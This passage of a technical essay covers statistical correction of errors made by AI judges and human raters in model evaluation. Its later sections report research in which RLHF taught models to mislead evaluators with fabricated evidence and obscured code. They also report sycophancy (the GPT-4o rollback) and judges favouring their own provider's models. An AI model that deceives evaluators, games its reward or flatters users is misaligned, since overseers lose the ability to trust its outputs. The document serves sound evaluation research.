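Lee and colleagues combine the sampling errors in the judge's marks and in both estimated error rates. For large samples, the squared standard error is

[ p*·(1 − p*)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp·(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p²·Se·(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of answers that only the judge has marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled answers that are truly wrong and truly right. Before applying the formula, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the judge's marks. Otherwise a judge that happened to make no mistakes on 20 answers would appear to have an error rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

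The interval was tested on a simulated judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. At each of 21 true accuracies between 0 and 100%, about 95% of the 95% intervals from 10,000 simulations contained the true value. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except near an accuracy of 75%, where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out.

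Another experiment used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous models. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and a tenth of the votes served as the calibration set. The intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of random splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

A developer can sometimes shorten the interval by choosing how many truly right and truly wrong answers to include in the calibration set. For judges with sensitivity and specificity close to 1, Lee and colleagues show that the best division is approximately

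m₀/m₁ = (1/p* − 1)·√( (1 − Sp)/(1 − Se) )

They suggest first labelling about ten answers of each kind to estimate the error rates, then using this rule to allocate the remaining labels. Suppose a model is right only 20% of the time, and the judge again has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge marks 42% of the answers right, and the rule assigns about 141 of 200 labels to truly wrong answers and 59 to truly right ones. With 1,000 judged answers, the standard error is 5.9 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for an even split. The exact variance formula would assign 172 labels to wrong answers and 28 to right ones, for a standard error of 5.7.

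Like any sampling by true label, the rule needs answers whose correctness somebody already knows, such as those from an old labelled benchmark.

### When the judge is barely better than chance

Statisticians call the formula's divisor, Se + Sp − 1, Youden's J. It is 0 for a judge at chance and 1 for a perfect judge, and it equals the rise in the share of answers the judge marks correct when true accuracy goes from 0 to 100%. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, that share rises only from 40% to 60%. The correction then divides by 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the share becomes an error of five points in the estimated accuracy.

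The developer also has to estimate J. With 200 random human labels and a model that is right 70% of the time, the estimate could easily fall between 0.05 and 0.35 when the true J is 0.2. The correction would then multiply errors by a factor of 3 to 20.

The same problem can occur with a good judge when the calibration set has too few labels of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For a film dataset, the calibration set contained only three items from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

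Low values of J are not unusual. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) gave two judges the reasoning two smaller models had written for exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with the final answer letter removed. J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67 across four subjects.

If people must label some answers anyway, a developer could report the accuracy in that sample. Lee and colleagues compared this with their correction, assuming the same number of human labels and unlimited AI-judged answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can be more precise only when J is above 0.71, meaning the judge is right more than 85% of the time. Just above that threshold, the correction helps only for models whose accuracy is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was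 good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen formula does badly in that comparison because it ignores the direct information in the human labels. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses it. For a rate, it takes the judge's average and adds the average human-minus-judge difference on the calibration set:

estimate = average judge mark on unlabelled answers + average of (human mark − judge mark) on labelled answers

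Suppose the judge marks 72% of 1,000 answers right. In a random sample of another 200, people mark 140 right and the judge marks 144 right. The judge's rate in that sample is 2 percentage points higher than people's, so we subtract 2 points from 72% and estimate the model's accuracy at 70%, without dividing by J.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge contributes:

estimate = average human mark on labelled answers + λ·(average judge mark on unlabelled answers − average judge mark on labelled answers)

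Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. Analysts choose the λ that minimises the variance, and this λ is smaller for worse judges.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. This assumes that the human-labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test. With the best λ, PPI++ has an even lower variance. It matches maximum likelihood, the method from the drug trial, and no standard estimator can get more precision from the same data.

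The table shows standard errors in percentage points, calculated with their variance formulas for a model that is 70% accurate, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 randomly chosen human labels.

| Method | Judge with Se 0.9, Sp 0.7 | Judge with Se 0.6, Sp 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| PPI | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| PPI++ | 2.7 | 3.2 |

With the better judge, PPI++ is as precise as using about 290 human labels alone. With the weaker judge, it is as precise as using 206, so marking 1,000 answers saves the developer six human labels.

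Chen and colleagues simulated judges with sensitivities and specificities from 0.6 to 0.8, using 2,000 answers, of which 1%, 5% or 10% had human labels. For all the corrected methods, the 90% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy close to 90% of the time or more. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals, and the Rogan–Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased when only 1% of answers had human labels.

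The same ordering appeared in Chatbot Arena votes on three pairs of models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were on average 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++ and maximum likelihood, 35 to 44 for PPI, and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But a standard interval from just the 41 to 49 votes in each calibration set would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so judges this weak did not reduce the number of human labels needed.

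*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when the judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates, bias correction cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### Reusing one calibration set for several models

Rogan–Gladen does have an advantage over PPI when the model's accuracy differs between the calibration set and the test set. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set that was 50% correct and calibration sets that were 25% to 75% correct, keeping the judge's sensitivity at 0.9 and its specificity at 0.7. The judge marks 60% of the test set right. In a calibration set that is 75% correct, the judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out, so PPI leaves the estimate at 60%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 50%, because it only requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets.

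A developer might therefore label one model's answers, estimate the judge's error rates once, and reuse them for every later model. Fiedler shows that PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula when adapted to reuse these estimates, so the adaptation has no advantage over that formula.

Sharing one calibration set across models assumes that the judge has the same error rates on each model. Suppose models A and B are both right 70% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of right answers from either model, but it rejects 80% of A's wrong answers and only 60% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are more persuasive. A calibration set with equal numbers of answers from both models gives a pooled specificity of 0.7.

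| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Judge's uncorrected rate | 69% | 75% | 6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, pooled error rates | 65% | 75% | 10 |
| PPI, pooled difference | 67% | 73% | 6 |
| Rogan–Gladen or PPI, separate calibration | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The pooled correction increases the false gap between the two models from 6 points to 10. It applies the same error rates to both models, so the corrected gap is the judge's gap divided by J, here 6/0.6 = 10. Dividing by J is right when the judge's random mistakes have shrunk a real gap, but in this example the judge's mistakes created the gap. With 10,000 judged answers per model and 200 human labels in total, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 7 to 13 points, so the developer would confidently but wrongly conclude that B is better.

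Calibrating on A alone is no safer, since it puts B's accuracy at 79%. Fiedler's formula for this error, rearranged, is

bias for B = [ p_B·(Se_B − Se_A) − (1 − p_B)·(Sp_B − Sp_A) ] / J_A

With the numbers above, this is 0.3 × 0.2/0.7, or about 9 points.

Real judges treat models differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a judge's own answers to mark other models' answers, so a model that made the same mistake as the judge got credit for it. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared AI judges' scores with expert human ratings for nine models. After allowing for general differences between judges, it also found that judges favoured their own and related models' responses.

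Newer judges also show large differences, and not always in favour of their own provider's models. Han and Kim had five judges assess 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and measured how far each judge departed from the human votes. Relative to other providers' models, Claude Opus 5.5 favoured its own provider's models by 17 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so by 19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 disfavoured its own provider's models by 14. The human votes were single votes by ordinary users, who may be wrong, but a correction meant to recover those votes would still have to allow for the judges' departures from them.

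Fiedler's exam questions avoid that difficulty because they have an answer key. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in percentage points. The shared calibration set contained only Qwen's answers.

| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
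|---|---|---|
| Judge's uncorrected rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24% when it was really 77%. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to use, even with twice as many labels. PPI++ correctly identified the more accurate model with no more labels than the shared correction, although it overstated that model's lead. Fiedler split the questions into calibration and test sets at random only once, so some of that overstatement may be due to chance.

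### Calibrating each model separately

Fiedler recommends using human labels on outputs from every model under comparison, preferably with PPI++, and asks developers to report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model with confidence intervals. Models should not share a calibration set if J differs clearly between them. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, but the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind with one judge and 6 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie.

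Separate calibration needs more human labels and usually supports weaker conclusions. With 200 human labels for each of models A and B, PPI would estimate a gap of zero, give or take 8 points. The shared correction used half as many labels and gave a much narrower interval, but that interval was centered on the wrong value.

A judge's error rates may also vary among one model's answers, for example with their length. In that case, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting the accuracy estimate for each group, and then combining the results.

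Methods that need no human labels cannot replace those that use them. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a statistical model fitted only to the judge's choices can separate bias from quality only by assuming how the two are related. It recommends checking that assumption with a few trusted labels for each judge and task. Adding a second judge does not always reveal errors either. In Han and Kim's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed on the winner in all 23 pairs of models where the human votes gave a clear result, but both were wrong about one pair.

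*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a cheaper compromise. A developer calibrates the judge on one model, then labels a small sample of each new model's outputs to test whether the calibrated scores are right on average. If they are not, the developer recalibrates or declines to report an accuracy for that model. In the paper's experiment, which used GPT-5's labels as the reference, the test flagged a deliberately unhelpful model whose calibrated scores were too high by 0.31 on average.

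A small sample will miss subtler errors. Among model A's answers, 91% of those the judge accepts and 23% of those it rejects are right. Applying these percentages to model B gives an estimated accuracy of 74% instead of the true 70%. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 700 labelled answers from B, which is enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 3 points without any judge.

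## Wrong answers that raters accept

Human raters, like AI judges, accept some wrong answers more readily than others. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an assertive tone makes raters miss factual errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its wrong answers harder to spot. Both experiments used models that are now far out of date, so the effects may differ in size for current ones.

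### Assertive answers and factual errors

Hosking and colleagues had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative, sound unsure, use complex language or use simple language, and included a baseline condition with no such instruction. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, a second rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The experiment covered 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations, including quality checks.

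The hidden instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers really contained. To check this, the researchers labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves and treated these as expert labels. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
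| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors in authoritative answers than in unsure ones (odds ratio 0.29), while the researchers found more (odds ratio 2.3). The researchers' percentages correspond to errors in 14 of 57 authoritative answers and 6 of 48 unsure ones, which gives their odds ratio a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 6.5. It is therefore unclear whether authoritative answers contained more errors, but crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors the researchers found in them.

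The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up, but they earned only £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for every type of error. Overall impressions may also have influenced their verdicts. In an earlier part of the study, crowdworkers marked answers shown with the wrong prompt as less factual, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. This alone does not show that tone biased the ratings, because better answers may also sound more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' labels is stronger evidence because the researchers separately judged whether the answers were right.

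### From error rates to sensitivity and specificity

The researchers' verdicts serve as a validation subsample, and the hidden instructions correspond to the drug trial's treatment arms. Here sensitivity (Se) is the share of factually correct answers that crowdworkers accept, and specificity (Sp) is the share of answers with a factual error that they flag.

For each condition, the published rates are the share of answers that contain an error, e, and the share that crowdworkers flag, f. The earlier formula connecting true and observed shares is then one equation with two unknowns, Se and Sp. The rates still set an upper limit on specificity, because crowdworkers cannot have flagged more wrong answers than they flagged in total. Specificity is at most f/e, which is 2.2/24.6 = 9% for authoritative answers and 7.1/12.5 = 57% for unsure ones. Specificity could be zero in both conditions if crowdworkers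 flagged only correct answers.

The rates also suggest that the error is differential. If sensitivity and specificity were the same in both conditions, and crowdworkers were better than chance, they would flag more answers in the condition with more errors. They flagged fewer. But at least two explanations fit the published numbers:

| | Unsure answers | Authoritative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1: wrong answers flagged | 57% | 9% |
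| Explanation 1: correct answers flagged | 0% | 0% |
| Explanation 2: wrong answers flagged | 8% | 8% |
| Explanation 2: correct answers flagged | 7% | 0.3% |

In the first explanation, an authoritative tone makes errors harder to notice. In the second, crowdworkers miss nearly all errors whatever the tone, but an unsure tone makes them distrust correct answers. Both explanations produce labels that favour authoritative answers, but a misclassification model would have to treat them differently, because tone affects how often wrong answers are accepted in the first and how often correct answers are rejected in the second.

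To choose between the explanations, we need to know which answers the crowdworkers and the researchers each flagged, then count the four combinations of their labels in each condition. Hosking and colleagues released item-level annotations in a public repository, *human-feedback-paper*, both before and after combining the crowdworkers' verdicts on each answer. A developer should validate the version the reward model will learn from, because a majority verdict and a single rating have different error rates.

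Even with these counts, the estimates would be rough. If crowdworkers flagged one of the 14 wrong authoritative answers, the 95% confidence interval for specificity would run from 0.2% to 34%.

### When the reference label is also wrong

The researchers had written the hidden instructions and suspected that an assertive tone would mislead raters. They describe their labels as "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". In a simple bias analysis that treats the crowdworkers' error rates as the true ones and assumes the researchers caught every real error, the researchers would have wrongly faulted 23% of the correct authoritative answers and 6% of the correct unsure ones. Mistakes on that scale seem unlikely, although a stricter standard for factual errors could explain part of the gap between the researchers' error rates and the crowdworkers'.

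Crowdworkers' flags can also be wrong. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers rechecked 108 spans that crowdworkers had marked as errors in automatically generated texts and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct. This figure has the same weakness, because it again treats the researchers' judgments as the reference.

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that read dental X-rays, separates three properties of a reference label: whether the labeler worked without seeing the data under test, how accurate the label is, and whether it measures the intended condition. Experts who read the same confident answer as the raters may label it more accurately, but they have still seen the data under test, and the answer's tone can sway them too.

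An imperfect reference can make raters look better or worse than they are. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* says the direction depends on whether the test and the reference tend to err on the same patients. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the confident response was better in 40%, and raters had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%. Suppose the experts choose the confident response in 98% of the pairs where it is better and in 20% of the pairs where it is worse. If their mistakes are independent of the raters' mistakes, the raters' specificity appears to be 59%, close to the true 60%. If the experts err only on pairs that the raters also get wrong, the raters' specificity appears to be 75%.

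In both cases the experts prefer the confident response in 51% of pairs, and the Rogan–Gladen formula, using the apparent error rates, also gives 51%. The correction brings the raters' labels into line with the experts', so it cannot remove a bias that the experts share.

Epidemiologists have formulas for correcting a test's sensitivity and specificity when the reference is imperfect. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* explains that these formulas need the reference's error rates and assume that the test and the reference err independently, given the true condition. That assumption fails when a confident tone misleads both raters and experts. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* suggests having several experts interpret the same cases, which shows how consistent they are, but experts who are all misled by the same persuasive argument will also agree with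 one another.

If nobody knows the reference's error rates, quantitative bias analysis can test a range of assumed rates, as *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan in the Interpretation of Non-Contrast Head CT in Acute Ischemic Stroke* did for radiologists' consensus readings. For preference labels, the range should include error rates for experts who favour the cue, since this is the most likely problem and would be missed by assuming that mistakes are unrelated to the cue.

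### Training a model on human approval

Wen and colleagues had better reference labels. Each question in their reading task had one correct and one incorrect option and was about a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people without time limits had already determined the correct option. The programming problems had an average of 34 unit tests each, which run a program on particular inputs and check its output. People had written these answers and tests in advance, so a persuasive model could not influence the labels.

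The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for each task and then trained it with reinforcement learning. They used three reward signals:

- For reading, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes.
- Also for reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question.
- For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest unit tests. This imitated human evaluators, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

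People then judged answers from the models before and after this training, without knowing which model had produced them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer to a reading question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. All earned more for correct verdicts.

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept, or one minus specificity. To compare the two models' rates fairly, Wen and colleagues used only questions that both models had answered wrongly.

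| Task and reward | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models' correctness barely improved. Each false positive rate comes from about 100 questions or fewer, so each increase could easily be 10 points larger or smaller. But in all three comparisons, most evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's answers. Lack of effort does not explain this, because readers used the full three minutes with both models and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

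Each reading question had only two options, so two models that both answered a question wrong gave the same answer. Only their supporting arguments differed. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the fabricated evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs also became harder to read and more often passed every test that an evaluator wrote.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for correctness alone, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the increase. However, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) found that training on correctness can also make solutions harder for people with limited time to judge. The same study trained one model to write solutions that a smaller model could check and another to write wrong solutions that would fool it. As training continued,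 people became better at judging the first model's solutions and worse at judging the second's.

### Problems with the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the reading experiment and found serious problems in its code. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, a few hundred words. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no good way to check whether it was right.

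Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not reappear, so the missing text may not have been its only cause.

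In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the original researchers said that common training software also shortens texts. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check long sources. Chandna and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

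Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues' evaluators did accept more wrong answers after the model's training, but the reading results are weak evidence of how much a well-designed RLHF pipeline would increase this error.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related problem. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating, but the model also made more misleading statements. The experiment does not show how often raters would notice them.

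### Why old error rates may not fit a new model

Suppose a developer measured raters' error rates on the old reading model and now wants to correct their verdicts on the new one. Assume that both models are right half the time and that raters accept 80% of right answers from either. With the false positive rates for the general reward model, raters accept 63% of the old model's answers and 75% of the new model's. Correcting the new figure with the old specificity of 0.533 gives

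(0.75 + 0.533 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.533 − 1) = 0.85

The developer would conclude that training had raised accuracy from 50% to 85%, when accuracy had not changed. The raters' error rates on one policy's answers did not hold for the next policy's. This resembles the problem of sharing one calibration set between models, but here the error rates should be expected to change, because training rewards whatever raters accept, including wrong answers that they fail to recognise.

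Reweighting can fix part of the problem. If the new model writes longer answers, the developer can give the old model's long answers more weight, using the ratio of how common they are in the two sets. To see what this leaves out, let x be the features the developer records, such as length, and u the ones the developer does not, such as how convincing the fabricated evidence is. The false positive rate is

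Σ P(accept | wrong, x, u) · P(u | wrong, x) · P(x | wrong)

where the sum runs over all combinations of x and u. Reweighting updates the last factor, the mix of recorded features among wrong answers. It keeps the old values of the first two.

For example, suppose raters accept 80% of wrong answers that have convincing evidence and 20% of those that don't. If half of the old model's long wrong answers have convincing evidence, raters accept 50% of its long wrong answers overall. If 90% of the new model's do, raters accept 74%. Weighting by length still gives an estimate of 50% for the new model, because neither the raters nor the length of these answers has changed.

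Recording more features helps only if the developer can measure the ones that matter. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from their model's internal activity. The method they used had worked well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on theirs.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they test advice about diet. Ackerman, Siddique and Stuart (2019), in *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction*, considered a trial in which participants reported how much sodium they ate. A separate validation study had compared such reports with urine tests, but only in people who had received no advice. In their model, the average reporting error is

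α₀ + α₁A + α₂X

where A is 1 for people who received the advice and 0 for everyone else, and X is a personal characteristic such as age. If the average of X is higher by β₁ in the validation study than in the trial, the borrowed error estimate is off by α₂β₁. Weighting the validation study to resemble the trial can remove this bias. It cannot reveal α₁, the effect of the advice itself on reporting, because nobody in the validation study received the advice. For preference labels, the new policy plays the part of the advice.

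*Leveraging External Validation Data* (Ross, Cole and colleagues, 2024) presents two more ways to adjust for characteristics that affect error rates and differ between studies. These methods also require researchers to have recorded those characteristics.

The problem can arise within a single training run. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) measured an AI evaluator's error rates on held-out data for macOS, Windows and Linux, then used them to correct the agent's rewards during training. These error rates become outdated if the agent learns to fail in ways that the evaluator mistakes for success. Even with up-to-date error rates, the standard correction cannot change which of two attempts at a task earns more. It puts each reward of 1 or 0 through the Rogan–Gladen formula, which shifts and stretches all the rewards equally when the task has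 one pair of error rates and Se + Sp is above 1. A failure that the evaluator accepts therefore still earns more than one it rejects. The correction can change that order only if the error rates depend on features of the attempts.

### Validating again on fresh outputs

To measure the new error rates directly, the developer has to randomly sample the new model's answers. Raters should judge them under the same conditions as before, and experts should provide reference labels. The developer would need to repeat this as training changes the policy, because a check at the start cannot cover what the policy learns later.

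Smaller changes take more labels to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 47% to 70% requires about 65 wrong answers from each model, while the same chance of detecting a rise from 47% to 57% requires about 390. If half of the answers are right, experts must judge about twice as many answers to find enough wrong ones.

A developer can spread this work over several rounds. In *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling to measure whole-person health in electronic health records*, researchers first checked the charts of 52 patients, drawn equally from four groups defined by the outcome and an error-prone health score. They then used the error rates they found to decide which patients to check next. For a new policy, the first round could similarly cover accepted and rejected answers with and without a cue, and later rounds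 could concentrate on the groups where error rates seem to have changed.

The experts' accuracy needs checking too, because answers that have become more convincing may also fool them. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check answers can be misled in the same way as their evaluators. Besides extra time, experts therefore need evidence that does not come from the model's argument, such as the source text or the results of running code.

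Some answers may still be too hard for the experts to judge, and leaving them out can bias the result. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* raises a similar concern about hospital records that researchers chose to check but could not find. If experts skip the most convincing wrong answers, raters will look more accurate than they are.

Without fresh reference labels, the developer can still vary the assumed false positive rate. In the example above, raters accept 75% of the new model's answers and 80% of its right answers.

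| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated accuracy of the new model |
|---|---|
| 47% (the old model's rate) | 85% |
| 55% | 80% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 65% | 67% |
| 70% | 50% |

The estimate falls faster as the false positive rate rises, and reaches zero at 75%. If the developer assumes that training leaves sensitivity unchanged and never makes wrong answers easier to spot, the old error rates give an upper limit of 85% on accuracy.

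## Raters who prefer answers that agree with the user

Raters can also accept a wrong answer because it agrees with what the user believes. A language model trained on such choices learns to confirm users' mistakes, a behaviour called sycophancy. Researchers have studied this error in raters' choices, reward models and trained policies.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices from the AI company Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to describe how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, then used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held fixed. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters chose. Raters also favoured truthful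 answers, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

In another experiment, crowdworkers without internet access chose between a persuasive answer that confirmed a misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

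In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, a few days after releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

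Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because users in a small trial liked it. That trial was a poor check on the thumbs-up data because both recorded what users liked.

### The average log-odds for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when raters' choices will produce a reward for agreement. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, show how raters value agreement against correction. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds by which raters favour the agreeing answer:

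B = average of log[ P(raters choose the agreeing answer) / P(raters choose the correcting answer) ]

The average covers the agreeing and correcting answers that the policy would write before training, weighted by how often it would write them.

The reward gap is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a mixed pair equal the difference between the two answers' rewards, so the average of these log-odds, B, equals the reward gap. This holds only if the Bradley–Terry model can represent the raters' preferences exactly and the reward model is flexible enough and has enough data to learn them.

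The gap B can be negative even when raters prefer agreeing answers in most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed pairs. The log-odds are +0.41 for the ordinary agreeing answers and −4.60 for the bad ones, so B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The reward model therefore gives agreeing answers a lower average score than correcting ones.

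The signs of B and the gap can also differ when raters' preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which one answer usually beats a second, the second usually beats a third, and the third usually beats the first. No set of scores can reproduce such a circle. In their example B is +0.32, but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove a lower limit:

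reward gap ≥ B − ε/(δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average difference between the raters' real choice probabilities and the fitted ones on mixed pairs, and all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the gap is at least B − 0.22.

A positive B does not always indicate rater error, because raters should favour agreement when the user is right. If the user is wrong, accurate raters would nearly always choose the correction and B would be strongly negative, so even a B of zero indicates many errors.

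### How often raters reward the wrong kind of agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated justified from unjustified agreement in three preference datasets. An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, checked more than 41,000 examples for agreement with claims that needed correcting and for pushback against valid ones. Preferred responses agreed inappropriately only slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

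These differences look small partly because in 80% to 87% of pairs, both responses had the fault or neither did. The table, calculated from the published shares, shows how often raters rejected the faulty response in the remaining pairs, where only one response had the fault.

| Dataset | Rejected inappropriate pushback | Rejected inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 74% | 45% |
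| HH-RLHF | 59% | 42% |
| Community Alignment | 61% | 50% |

The columns roughly correspond to sensitivity and specificity, with agreement as the cue. In all three datasets, raters were better at rejecting unjustified disagreement than unjustified agreement, as expected if their errors lean toward agreement. In HH-RLHF the two rates add up to about 1, so the raters' choices contain almost no information about whether agreeing was right. The log-odds in favour of inappropriate agreement were 0.32 in HH-RLHF, 0.21 in Chatbot Arena and 0.02 in Community Alignment.

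The counterparts are rough because responses also differ in other ways, and raters may have had good reasons to choose a response with one of these faults. The grader also makes mistakes, and matched human judgements on about 92% of responses in one check. If its errors on the two responses in a pair were independent, they alone would make about 15% of pairs appear to differ, which is the share the grader found to differ on inappropriate agreement in HH-RLHF. These errors pull the percentages towards 50%, so the raters' real preferences may be stronger than those in the table.

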